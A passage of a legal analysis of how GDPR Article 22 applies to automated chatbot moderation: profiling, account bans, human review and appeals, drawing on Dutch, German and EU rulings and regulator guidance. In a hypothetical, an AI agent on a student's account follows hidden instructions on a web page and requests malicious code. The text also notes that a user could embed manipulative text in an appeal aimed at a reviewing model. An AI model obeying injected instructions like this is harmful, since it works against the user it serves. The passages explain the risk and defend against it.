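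There is a strong case that **a score that builds up over weeks** is profiling. The system combines several events to estimate how reliable an account holder is, much as the speed camera's operator does when it takes repeat offences into account. OpenAI's extra check on users with many recent risky requests fits this description even if the underlying rule is only a count. Social media companies use comparable measures. According to Pinsent Masons, the Amsterdam court in Mekić's case ordered X to provide insight into its "reputation scores", its labels and the system that logs all moderation of an account. The EDPB's draft also expects content moderation to meet the criterion of "evaluation or scoring", one of the signs that a company must carry out a data protection impact assessment. That test is separate from Article 22, but it shows how regulators see these systems.

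According to the Article 29 Working Party, sorting people by a known characteristic such as age is not necessarily profiling. Checking the date of birth a user entered against a minimum age of 18 uses a known characteristic. Anthropic's systems instead look for signs that a user is a minor. Software of this kind typically learns which signs are common among minors and then applies the pattern to an individual. This matches the Working Party's three stages of profiling: collecting data, finding correlations and applying them to a person. Anthropic also uses the result to act against that person, so the exception for statistics does not apply. In its final guidelines, the EDPB tells online platforms not to rely on the DSA's child protection article alone to store an estimated age permanently. A permanently stored estimate could affect how the service treats the user long after the original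 check.

A flag is most clearly a decision about a person when the classifier estimates whether the user is planning an attack, because the score predicts an individual's future conduct, as SCHUFA's score predicted repayment. A system can infer this intent from a single conversation. According to the EDPB's draft, the DSA provides no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible criminal offences. A company would therefore need a legal basis from elsewhere.

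Profiling is therefore likely once the company draws a conclusion about the sender or lets old flags influence how it treats new messages. To keep a message-level classifier outside the profiling rules, a company would need to delete or isolate the classifier's results and gate only the message.

### Accounts that do not match one person

Article 22 assumes an identifiable human being at the other end. Chatbot accounts don't always have one, and some have several.

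A logged-out user may still be identifiable. The GDPR's definition of personal data includes online identifiers, so a flag attached to a cookie or an IP address can be personal data if the company can use it to distinguish one visitor from others. If the company keeps no identifier and the prompts don't reveal who wrote them, there is probably no data subject and Article 22 does not apply. Under Article 11, a controller that can't identify the person behind the data does not have to answer an access request unless the person supplies enough information to be identified. Article 11 does not remove the Article 22 prohibition in the same way. A visitor whom a company automatically excludes using a cookie might therefore have the protection of Article 22 but struggle to get an explanation.

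Company accounts are harder to assess because companies are not data subjects. If the Lyon tester works as a sole trader, the tester is the customer and the analysis is the same. If the subscription belongs to the tester's limited company, a ban ends the company's contract. But the tester typed every prompt, and the flags describe what the tester did, so they remain the tester's personal data. The tester can argue that the ban "similarly significantly affects" them even though its legal effect falls on the company. This argument is strong where the provider knows that the account has one user, and becomes weaker as the number of users grows.

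If a provider blocks only one employee's login on an employer's account because of that employee's prompts, it has acted on data about an identifiable person. The employer's ownership of the contract should not prevent the employee from invoking Article 22. If the provider instead suspends the whole organisation, colleagues who never triggered a flag also lose access. The Article 29 Working Party accepts that one person's actions can significantly affect another, and gives the example of a card company that lowers a customer's credit limit for reasons other than that customer's own repayment history. But the card company made a decision about an individual customer. The colleagues have a weaker case because the provider made a decision about their employer and did not evaluate any of them.

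If the employer's software automatically removes any employee the provider flags, the removal and the flag may both be decisions, as with the Spanish firm and the Dublin vendor.

When an automated agent runs a person's account, the classifier may be evaluating the agent's behaviour rather than the person's. Suppose Marta lets an AI agent use her account to collect sources for her paper on ransomware. The agent opens a web page with hidden instructions, follows them and requests malicious code. The company's system then suspends Marta, who neither wrote nor saw the request. On the broad reading of Article 22, this makes little difference because the account is hers, so the flag is information relating to her, and the company has used it to exclude her.

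On the narrow reading, the company could argue that it evaluated software, not Marta. That argument fails if the company treats the episode as evidence that she is untrustworthy, for example by lowering a trust score that also applies to her in other products. It is more persuasive if the company only disconnects the agent and leaves her own access intact. The GDPR does not apply where an agent works for a company and neither its account nor its messages relate to an identifiable person.

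### A flag with no consequences yet

Companies also store flags that have not led to any action. Suppose a classifier flags the Lyon tester on Monday, but the tester notices no change until the company automatically closes the account on Friday. Monday's flag was probably only preparation for the closure. SCHUFA's score counted as a decision because a bank drew strongly on it, but the company did not act on Monday's flag until Friday.

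The Court's worry about a gap in protection does not change this when the same company stores the flag and imposes the ban, because the tester can challenge Friday's ban and the company holds all the information about how Monday's flag contributed to it.

Some flags have consequences that are easy to miss. If Monday's flag puts the tester's later prompts through an extra check or lowers the threshold for blocking them, the company has already changed how it treats the tester. That change is a measure within the broad meaning of "decision", and whether Article 22 covers it then depends on how serious its effects are.

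Before the company acts on the flag, the tester can still request the stored data and have mistakes corrected. The Article 29 Working Party applies the rights to rectification and erasure to both the score assigned to a person and the data used to produce it. A correction on Wednesday could prevent the ban on Friday, but only if the tester knows or suspects that the flag exists.

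## Which blocks and bans affect a person significantly

Article 22 covers the extra checks that follow Monday's flag only if they have legal effects on the Lyon tester or "similarly significantly" affect the tester. The GDPR doesn't define either phrase. Most account bans probably meet this condition, but most blocked replies probably don't, even if they are fully automated.

### Legal effects and similarly significant effects

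Legal effects include changes to a person's rights under a contract. The Article 29 Working Party lists cancellation of a contract as an example, alongside denial of a housing benefit and refusal of entry to a country.

The test for other effects is more flexible. Under the Working Party's 2018 criteria, which the Rechtbank Amsterdam applied to Danny Mekić's hidden Twitter account, the effects must be great or important enough to deserve attention. The decision must have the potential to do at least one of the following:

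- significantly affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices;
- affect the person for a long time or permanently;
- in the most extreme case, exclude people or discriminate against them.

Since one of these is enough, a restriction that lasts only a few days can be significant if it does serious damage in that time. Because of the word "potential", a court can also consider effects the decision could have had, even if they never occurred. But the effect must still be comparable to a legal one, such as losing a benefit, so irritation or a few wasted minutes won't meet the test.

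### Whether ending a paid contract is enough

If cancelling a contract is a legal effect, an automated ban on a paying user meets the condition even if the user had forgotten about the subscription. The wording of Article 22(1) supports this reading because it requires only other effects to be significant, and the word "similarly" suggests that the legislature considered legal effects significant by nature.

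A company could object that this literal reading treats a €20 chatbot subscription like a residence permit. The Working Party also wrote that Article 22 covers only effects with a serious impact, so a court might require even legal effects to be serious. The Court of Justice did not have to settle this in SCHUFA, because the refusal of a loan was serious enough under either reading. The literal reading fits the text better, and a company that bans paying users automatically should expect a regulator to adopt it.

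Free accounts may also involve a contract. In *Mangels Anhörung unwirksame Löschung von Beiträgen in sozialen Netzwerken* (OLG München, 2026), Munich's higher regional court found that a social network's terms of use formed a contract with a man whose account the operator had permanently deactivated. The court treated the deactivation as a termination without notice, for which the operator had to prove good cause, and ordered the operator to restore the account. The court applied German contract law, so the judgment supports only the first step of the argument, that closing an account ends a contract.

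Whether a milder measure affects contractual rights depends on what the company promised. If the terms clearly allow the company to withhold some replies or answer with another model, a user affected by either measure has probably lost nothing the contract guaranteed. But the company can't rely on invalid terms. The Munich court also found that 30-day restrictions on the man's account breached the contract, because the network's terms gave users no binding right to a hearing.

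Applicants for vetted access usually have no contractual right to it, so a refusal can fall under Article 22 only if its practical effects are serious enough.

### The Mekić ruling

The Amsterdam court's July 2024 ruling is the closest precedent for a restricted chatbot account. Mekić learned of the restriction only when other users told him they couldn't find him.

The court gave two reasons why the restriction affected Mekić significantly. First, he used the account to present himself professionally, so the loss of reach affected his work. Second, Twitter had imposed the restriction under its child abuse policy. If it had reported him to NCMEC, an American organisation that combats child abuse, he might have faced a criminal complaint in the United States and been refused entry there.

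Twitter denied making any such report, and the court did not find enough evidence that it had. The court still took the risk into account. It also did not treat the restriction's five-day duration as an obstacle to finding a significant effect.

Mekić did not need to show a large financial loss either. He had a paid X Premium subscription, and he claimed $1.87 in damages in a companion case that he won a day later (Golunova, 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*).

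Because the decision was significant, the court held that Twitter should have told Mekić about the restriction when it imposed it, along with the next steps and possible consequences, so that he could object. Twitter also answered his access request badly, first referring him to parts of its privacy policy and taking three months to identify the post that had triggered the restriction. The court ordered Twitter to give him information, such as the factors the system had considered, in enough detail for him to understand the reasons for the decision and contest it.

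The court granted only some of his requests. It rejected those for information about a blacklist and about data shared with NCMEC, because he had not shown that Twitter had put him on such a list or sent such data. It added that he had no right to the algorithm itself, which he had not requested.

Twitter relied on trade secrets and said it feared that Mekić would publish them, which the court considered barely substantiated. The judgment records no argument by Twitter that disclosure would help people abuse the platform, but X did warn about circumvention on appeal. According to ICTRecht, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal mostly rejected that warning for lack of concrete evidence but allowed X to withhold exact timestamps, which could help bots.

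The ruling shows that a short and reversible restriction can be significant, but only some of its reasoning applies to chatbots. Unlike an X account, a chatbot account is usually private, so suspending it doesn't make its owner harder to find. The court's point about work applies directly to the Lyon tester, who uses the model to earn a living. Its point about reports to the authorities applies wherever an AI company might pass a user's prompts to the police.

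### Other rulings on restricted accounts

A month before the Mekić ruling, the Ghent Court of Appeal ruled on measures Meta had taken against a politician's Facebook page. Meta had deleted some of his posts, put warnings on the page and reduced its reach for most of 2021. *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* (Stolle, 2024) explains that the court held that only the reduced reach had legal or similarly significant effects, because it limited a politician's ability to spread his message.

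For a safety classifier, blocking a reply resembles deleting a post, and restricting a whole account resembles reducing the user's reach. The court also considered the user's occupation, so the same reduction might not have been significant for someone who posted holiday photos. It stressed that its judgment does not automatically apply to other cases.

A German ruling on damages went further in the company's favour. The law firm Loschelder (2022) reports that the Frankfurt Higher Regional Court refused to award a user damages under the GDPR for the suppression of a single post. The court called the suppression a trivial inconvenience and noted that it served to protect other users from hate speech. The ruling isn't a finding on significance under Article 22, because a claim for damages requires harm, whereas Article 22 concerns the effects of a decision. But it suggests that courts will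 treat some content blocks as trivial.

Regulators have more readily found a significant effect where an account is someone's source of income. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automatically blocking drivers' accounts. The French regulator, CNIL, which received the original complaints, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the blocks significantly affected drivers because they could no longer work and earn money through the platform. This applied to both temporary blocks for suspected fraud and permanent blocks for low ratings. Uber has appealed, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

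### The UK regulator's guidance

The UK's ICO has written the most detailed official guidance on when automated moderation has significant effects. Its main point is that the same measure can affect two users very differently, so removing a single video is significant in its example of a creator who lives on video revenue. In *Does article 22 apply to our use of profiling tools?*, the ICO adds that a ban from a service may significantly affect some users, for example by causing financial loss or discrimination, but not others. The ICO expects nudges that prompt users to reconsider their behaviour to have less effect than bans or reports to law enforcement.

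Both documents interpret UK law, which Parliament has since changed. The new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to VinciWorks' *A computer cut off their income*, and they allow such decisions in more circumstances than the EU's GDPR does. The test for significance has changed less. Under the ICO's draft guidance on the amended law, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the test is still whether a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect.

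The draft lists areas of life to consider, including finances, employment, education, health, reputation and access to essential private services. It gives the example of a bank account that an automated system freezes over possible fraud. An account suspension by a safety classifier is similar in one respect, because the system restricts the account on suspicion and the customer suffers the consequences while the company finds out whether the suspicion was correct.

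The guidance is helpful in the EU because it is a detailed interpretation of almost the same words. The Amsterdam and Ghent courts similarly looked at what the user did with the account.

### The five gating actions, from mildest to most serious

**A blocked reply** is very unlikely to affect a person significantly on its own. The user can rephrase the request, ask another service or look the answer up, and the Ghent and Frankfurt rulings on single posts support this conclusion. A block could be significant in rare, urgent cases, for example if a classifier blocks a question about an overdose and the user has nobody else to ask.

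Repeated checks and blocks are a more common problem. If a flag on an account subjects every request to an extra check for weeks, the effect is closer to a restriction of the whole service. A court should then assess the restriction as a whole, because each blocked reply would seem trivial on its own. Even so, delays and occasional blocks would probably be significant only if they disrupted someone's work or studies.

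**A switch to a weaker model** usually matters little, because the user still gets an answer and can often return to the stronger model for the next question. It matters more to someone who pays specifically for the stronger model and needs it for work that the classifiers regularly flag, such as a freelance biologist who might lose hours each week to weaker answers. But if the subject triggers the classifier and anyone who asked the same question would be switched, the biologist's problem is mainly that the product does not suit biology. Anthropic advises against using its Fable models for biology research, so customers can learn this before they subscribe.

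The effect is more likely to be significant if the company distrusts one person's account and moves that person to a weaker model for an extended period. Not telling the user would make the effect worse, because they might rely on poorer answers for weeks instead of trying another provider. Mekić similarly did not know why people couldn't find him.

**An identity or age check** can be a minor interruption or amount to a ban. A five-minute check that leaves the account open in the meantime is hardly significant for an adult with a passport to hand. A check is more serious for someone who has no accepted document, whose document is with an embassy, or whose face the software repeatedly misreads. If the error rate is higher for people of a particular ethnic origin or with a disability, the check may also lead to discrimination, which the Working Party counts among the most extreme effects.

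An adult whom Anthropic's systems mistake for a minor loses access before the age check, and is in the same position as a suspended user until they pass it. A company could reduce the effect by keeping stored work available, offering another way to prove age and reviewing failed checks quickly.

**A refused application for vetted access** leaves the applicant with the ordinary models. A student who wants to experiment with a less restricted model will probably only be disappointed. The Lyon tester may lose a client to a competitor whom the company has approved. That resembles the preamble's example of online recruitment, because an automated system can keep a person from getting paid work.

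The tester would have a stronger case with evidence of a lost contract, repeated refusals, or a client who requires that particular model. The case is weaker if a rival's programme, a model with downloadable weights or conventional security software can do the job. Being able to reapply to Anthropic after a week limits the harm if the second attempt could realistically succeed. Withdrawing existing access is generally more serious than refusing a request for access, because the tester may have accepted work that depends on it.

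**An account ban** is the most serious of the five. It removes every function at once, usually without an end date, and it ends any contract the user has with the company. Even if a court required more than the loss of a cheap subscription, several other consequences could make the ban significant:

- *Stored work.* A long-term user may have months of conversations, project files and instructions in the account, and the loss is greater if the company restricts the export of data after a ban.
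- *Livelihood or studies.* Marta lost access in the week her paper was due, so even a three-day suspension could have cost her a grade.
- *Other services.* If the same login also opens the user's email or documents, a ban over one prompt can cut the user off from much more than a chatbot.
- *Reports to the police.* A report can lead to an investigation, a search or difficulties at a border, and the user can't undo it by opening an account elsewhere.

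A report to the police should be assessed separately from any ban it accompanies. A report that a system sends automatically may be a significant decision even if the company leaves the account open. The Amsterdam court gave weight to the possibility of a report, so an actual report should count for more.

A brief suspension of a casual user's free account is at the other end of the range. If the company restores the account the next morning and the user has lost no work, the effect is unlikely to be significant. A permanent ban on the same user is a less clear case, because it excludes the user indefinitely and may end a contract, but does the user little practical harm.

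### Whether a chatbot is too easy to replace

AI companies can argue that even a permanent ban does not affect a user significantly, because a chatbot is one consumer service among many. A user banned from Claude can open a ChatGPT or Gemini account within minutes, often for free, whereas someone who loses a state benefit cannot get it from another provider. The companies' argument is persuasive for someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinners and stores nothing in it.

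The GDPR's preamble treats the refusal of an online credit application and the rejection of a job applicant as significant, even though the customer can try another bank and the applicant can apply to another employer. Having alternatives can therefore reduce a decision's effect on a person without making it insignificant.

Some German account holders have sued under competition law, where the platform's market position matters. LHR's *Instagram account blocked* describes a July 2025 judgment in which a Berlin court held that deactivating an Instagram account without first hearing the user can be an abuse of a dominant position, except in urgent cases. Article 22 does not require dominance, so a small AI company's ban can meet the test if it harms the person enough.

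Substitutes also become less adequate as people rely on one assistant for more of their work. A user can replace a bare chatbot in minutes, but not an assistant that remembers two years of projects and runs tasks in other programs. Someone who switches providers has to rebuild that history and those connections, and may find that the new provider's classifiers block the same legitimate security work. This argument depends on how the person uses the service, so a banned user who makes it would benefit from describing the lost files, deadlines or clients in as much detail as possible.

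In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (February 2025), the Court of Justice considered a case in which a phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. Other operators existed, and the contract cost less than many chatbot subscriptions. The case makes it harder to argue that refusing someone a cheap, replaceable service can never affect them significantly.

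The case is a limited precedent. The Court was asked what explanation the customer was owed, not how serious it is to lose a phone contract. A poor credit score can also lead several operators to refuse a customer, whereas a ban by one AI company normally does not affect an account with another. That difference would disappear if several AI companies bought scores from the same vendor. For example, if the Dublin vendor's score of 93 led three coding assistants to reject Marta, she could not switch from one to another.

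A company that bans thousands of users a day cannot know which of them have a deadline or a client waiting. The ICO advises organisations that make decisions at scale to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can reliably separate the people who will suffer significant effects from those who won't. An AI company could try to tell them apart by asking users about their jobs and finances, but that would mean collecting more personal data, mostly about people it has no reason to suspect. It is simpler to treat every automated ban as significant and assess only the milder measures individually.

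## Human involvement before a decision and on appeal

Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, so a company that treats every automated ban as significant can still keep a ban outside the article by having a person make the decision. For example, a moderator could properly review the Lyon tester's conversation before the account closes. If software makes the decision and the company relies on the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) gives the user a right to human intervention afterwards. A moderator who reads the conversation a week later can correct the ban, but Article 22 still applies to it.

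### What makes human involvement meaningful

The GDPR does not specify how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. According to the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, a company can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". The guidelines require whoever oversees the decision to have the authority and competence to change it and to consider all the relevant data. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) turned this into practical advice in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Together, the two documents suggest a four-part test: authority, competence, access to the evidence, and time.

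Reviewers have authority if they are allowed to overrule the classifier and feel able to do so. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes Polish job centres where staff learned from a handbook that the system recorded every change they made. They feared punishment for errors and rarely went against the algorithm. A moderator instructed to close every account that scores above 90 has even less authority, because there is nothing left to decide.

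A competent reviewer understands both the classifier and the subject matter it screens. The reviewer needs a general idea of how the classifier reaches its results and how often it is wrong. In the Lyon tester's case, the reviewer must also be able to tell an authorised security test from preparation for an attack, which many moderators could not do. If no single person has both kinds of knowledge, the Dutch draft suggests using a team.

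A reviewer has to see more than the classifier's score. One who sees only "malware, 0.93" has no other information with which to assess the result. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to look at other information. For a flagged chat, that information would include the surrounding messages, the account's history and anything the user has submitted, such as a client's written permission for a security test.

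The time a reviewer needs depends on the case. The Dutch draft cites research on a large social network whose moderators typically had only a few seconds for each item. A few seconds may be enough to recognise an obvious scam, but not to follow forty messages about network security.

Even reviewers who have all four may defer to the software, a tendency known as automation bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an experiment on this bias in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of experience. The EDPS recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it were operating on its own.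 It offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

A company can test its reviewers for this problem. The Dutch draft suggests planting wrong results to see whether reviewers notice, mixing in people the algorithm did not select, and tracking how often reviewers overrule it. The final version, published in July 2025, still covers override rates, along with manageable workloads and real authority for reviewers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

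### The Uber and Ola rulings

The best-known court test of human involvement concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber deactivated for alleged fraud, telling them that the decision was final. According to Uber's account in BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software called ERAF looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's information before they confirmed or ruled out fraud.

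In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's explanation of how it deactivated accounts. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, two employees had to agree before Uber could deactivate an account, and the court found that this was "meaningful human intervention".

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers on 4 April 2023. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case, the risk team worked in Krakow, and the court had no examples or figures showing that the team ever spoke to drivers after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be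 much more than "a purely symbolic act", in Turner's (2023) translation. It therefore treated the three deactivations as solely automated, and it held that they had legal effects because Uber had ended its agreements with the drivers.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, and the court considered the interview enough to make human intervention plausible.

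BDK Advokati conclude from the judgment that people must have a real opportunity to give their view before the company decides. That goes further than Article 22, which does not require an interview before a human makes a decision. The interview is better understood as evidence that a human was involved. Uber could prove that a person had dealt with the fourth driver's case, but for the other three it could describe only its usual procedure. An AI company that says its moderators confirm each ban can expect a court to ask what a moderator did in the particular case.

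The court ruled against the ride-hailing company Ola on the same day. Drivers had asked Ola for information including their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile". The court treated the calculation of the fraud score as an automated decision, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary, the court held that Ola had wrongly refused the requests and owed the drivers enough information to understand or challenge the decisions. Ola's fraud score is the closer parallel to an account-level misuse score, while Uber's risk team is closer to a moderation team.

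### Why most flags can be wrong

Reviewers' workload depends on how many flags the classifier produces and how many are correct. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 10,000 misuse it. Its classifier flags 95% of those 10,000 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Users | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who misuse the service | 10,000 | 95% | 9,500 |
| Everyone else | 99,990,000 | 0.1% | 99,990 |
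| Total | 100,000,000 | | 109,490 |

Only 9,500 of the 109,490 flags, or about 8.7%, are correct. The detector rarely flags an innocent user, but innocent users outnumber the others by almost 10,000 to one, so false flags far outnumber correct ones.

Reviewing the flags at ten minutes each takes about 18,250 hours, or a year's work for roughly eleven full-time reviewers at 1,700 hours each. A company with 100 million users could probably afford this if it screened its users once a year. If the detector produced the same number of new flags every month, the company would need almost 130 reviewers.

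The company could cut the work to about 900 hours by allowing 30 seconds per flag, but few reviewers could check a conversation properly in that time. Sending them fewer false flags would work better. If the company reduced the false-flag rate to 0.01% without missing more misuse, reviewers would see about 19,500 flags, almost half of them correct, and need 3,250 hours to review them. Raising the threshold alone would probably not achieve this, because doing so usually means missing more misuse. The company might need a second classifier, or might wait for several flags on an account before sending it to a reviewer.

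A low override rate counts against a company only if there is independent evidence of how often its classifier is wrong. In the example, reviewers of the original 109,490 flags should reject about 91 in every 100, so a team that confirmed nearly all of them would plainly not be doing its job. If 99% of a different classifier's flags were correct, careful reviewers would confirm nearly all of them.

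The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes. A detector that is wrong 91% of the time should not close accounts by itself. It might still be useful for choosing which accounts a person should review, as long as nothing happens to the user before that review.

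### Four ways to involve a reviewer

Users expect a reply within seconds, so a moderator can't realistically approve in advance each decision to block a reply or switch a user to a weaker model. Decisions to ban a user or refuse an application for vetted access can usually wait for human review.

An automatic ban with an appeal needs the least reviewer time. If 3.5% of the 109,490 flagged users in the example appealed, reviewers would need only about 640 hours. But nearly 100,000 people would lose their accounts by mistake, and most of them would stay banned because they never appealed. If the ban's effects are significant, the company still needs an exception, because the ban is solely automated when it takes effect.

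Bans can fall outside Article 22 if a person confirms each one before it takes effect. The Dutch government considers automated risk selection by public bodies to be outside the prohibition if the person selected faces consequences only after meaningful human handling, and if the body meets certain conditions. It was responding to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), which dealt with software that selects tax returns and benefit applications. The same reasoning should apply to a classifier that only queues accounts for human review. An application for vetted access would also fall outside the article if an employee read it and decided.

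Uber used this design and lost because it could not show that its reviewers' confirmation was real. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently review decisions with legal effects or a high impact, but having two reviewers was not enough to persuade the appeal court in Uber's case. A useful record would show what each reviewer opened, how long they spent on it, what they concluded and why. Reviewers who approve almost every ban without reading the conversation rely on the classifier's score much as TeamBank "drew strongly" on SCHUFA's credit score.

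Reviewing a sample of bans works as quality control but does little to change their legal status. The EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate for auditing decision logs. At that rate, reviewers in the hypothetical service would read about 10,950 cases, and the other 98,540 or so users would lose their accounts without human review. Article 22 applies to each decision, so reviewing Marta's ban doesn't add human involvement to the Lyon tester's. If reviewers read the sample only after the bans take effect, even the sampled bans were solely automated when they were made. If a company sends borderline scores to moderators but lets software ban everyone above a higher threshold, the bans above that threshold are still solely automated.

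However, sampling is an efficient way to measure errors. If reviewers spent around 170 hours checking 1,000 randomly chosen bans and judged them correctly, they could estimate the share of wrong bans to within about two percentage points.

The last design suspends the account automatically and leaves the decision on a permanent ban to a person. This is useful when the user may be carrying out an attack, because the company can stop the activity at once and investigate afterwards. If the later review is meaningful, the permanent ban is a human decision. But the suspension has already taken effect without human review, and may itself be an Article 22 decision.

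Uber offered a similar defense of the driver suspensions for which the Dutch authority fined it. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber described its suspensions for suspected fraud as usually brief and said it did not permanently deactivate such accounts without human review. The authority nevertheless treated the temporary blocks as automated decisions. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022, and Uber's appeal could still change the outcome.

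Suspending a casual user's chatbot account overnight probably falls outside Article 22 because it is much less serious than cutting off a driver's income. A company that uses this design can reduce its risk by reviewing suspensions within hours, starting with accounts that people seem to use for work, and by restricting only the function that caused concern. For example, it could stop the Lyon tester from requesting exploit code while leaving stored files and ordinary chat available. Promising human confirmation won't help the company much if a review backlog regularly keeps accounts suspended for a week.

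### What review on appeal requires

To provide the human intervention that Article 22(3) requires, an employee has to consider whether the ban was right. Checking only that the classifier produced a score of 0.93 is not enough.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens writes that its draft advice on human involvement before a decision is also relevant to this later review, although it did not write the draft for that purpose. The reviewer therefore also needs authority, competence, evidence and time. At this stage, the reviewer also has the user's account of events. The Lyon tester might attach the client's authorisation, and Marta might explain that an agent followed hidden instructions on a web page. The reviewer has to read what they send and be able to act on it. If the company's policy allows only the classifier team to lift a ban, and that team never departs from the score, the reviewer's opinion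 makes no difference.

The user also needs to know roughly what the ban was for. If they are told only that they violated a policy, they have to guess which of several hundred conversations to explain, and an appeal form with a large text box is of limited use.

Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* tells banned users to log in and fill out an appeal form, and says that its Safeguards team "can further investigate" why it disabled the account. This shows that a team can investigate, but not that a person considers every appeal. Separate rules for online platforms may require some services to involve qualified staff in handling complaints.

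Many people may never use the right. PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. A company can address this fairly easily by mentioning the right in the ban notice and linking to the form.

### Whether a language model may assist the reviewer

Article 22 does not forbid reviewers from using software. A language model could translate a conversation, find the flagged passages in a long history or check whether the user's explanation matches the dates in the account. This could give the reviewer more of the ten minutes to judge the case. The model could also hide personal details unrelated to the flag. The EDPS recommends masking sensitive data that reviewers don't need, which matters when the evidence is somebody's private chats.

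The difficulty begins when the model recommends an outcome. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that whatever reviewers see first tends to anchor their judgement, and that a label such as "potential fraudster" can influence how they read everything after it. A summary that opens with "user sought working ransomware" could have the same effect on a reviewer of Marta's account, even if page three of the conversation shows she was writing a university paper. If the reviewer reads only the summary and clicks "uphold", the model has in effect decided the appeal.

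One remedy in the Dutch draft is to have reviewers make some decisions before they see the algorithm's output. On appeals, a reviewer could read the flagged exchange and the user's statement, record a provisional view, and only then open the model's analysis. The reviewer also needs access to the original conversation, because a summary can leave out the sentence that decides the case. A malicious user might also include text in the appeal designed to manipulate the model, which is another reason not to leave the recommendation to the model.

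A model that decides appeals alone does not provide human intervention, even if it is more accurate than people. Meta said in March 2026 that it would give AI a larger role in both enforcement and appeals. Its spokesman defended the change by saying that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026). More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. If Meta's figures are right, they are a good reason to use the tools before and during human review. But where Article 22(3) applies, the user has a right to human intervention however accurate the software is.

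### What an instant rejection suggests

Users often suspect that nobody read their appeal because the rejection arrived so quickly. Two people described such rejections on OpenAI's community forum. In *False-Positive Deactivation & Instant Appeal Auto-Rejection Bug*, seeyoshirun, a ChatGPT subscriber in Australia, reported losing an account over alleged child abuse material and said the conversations were adult fiction. A form rejection arrived 16 minutes after OpenAI confirmed the appeal. In *Caught in a False-Positive Wave*, Vetalsmirnov reported losing both a developer account and a personal one, and having an appeal rejected within seconds.

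The rejection of the appeal within seconds is fairly strong evidence of automation, because nobody can open an account's history, read an explanation and reach a considered view in that time. A person may still have examined the account before the ban, and software may then have rejected an appeal that contained nothing new. That examination could keep the ban outside Article 22, so there would be no right to human intervention under Article 22(3).

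Sixteen minutes is weaker evidence that no person reviewed the case, because a reviewer who started at once could have spent ten minutes on it. The standard wording doesn't settle the matter either, because companies with thousands of appeals have good reason to use templates for human decisions too. A long wait also doesn't prove that a person was involved. Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal, waited a week before Meta rejected her appeal and told her that she could not request another review, according to The Next Web.

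Both forum posts give only the user's side. In each thread, an OpenAI employee asked for the case number and moved the discussion to private support, so a person eventually became involved, but neither thread includes the outcome. If the employee's colleagues considered the user's explanation and could reverse the ban, the later review might satisfy Article 22(3) where the article applies, though users shouldn't have to complain in public to get it.

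A suspiciously fast rejection gives a user in the EU reason to ask whether a person reviewed the appeal, what material that person considered, and whether they could have lifted the ban. The company has the logs needed to answer these questions, and the GDPR makes controllers responsible for demonstrating compliance. After the Uber ruling, a general description of the appeals team may not be enough.

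### What the published figures can and cannot show

Anthropic publishes the most useful figures among the large AI companies. Its *Platform Security* (2025) covers the second half of 2024, and later editions of the company's transparency page continue the series. The figures for appeals and reversals in the second half of 2025 come from *Public Data. Public Sources*, compiled by the campaign site No AI Lockout.

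| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Banned users can appeal by asking Anthropic to review the ban, and Anthropic calls a reversal an "appeal overturn". Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. The figures may not be comparable across periods, because the definition of a ban may have changed. With the figures for early 2025, Anthropic mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, but from the second half of 2025 it also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on supported regions.

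No AI Lockout found no comparable table of bans and appeals from OpenAI. OpenAI's transparency pages give 299 government requests for user data and 107,817 child safety reports to NCMEC for July to December 2025, but neither figure is a count of bans.

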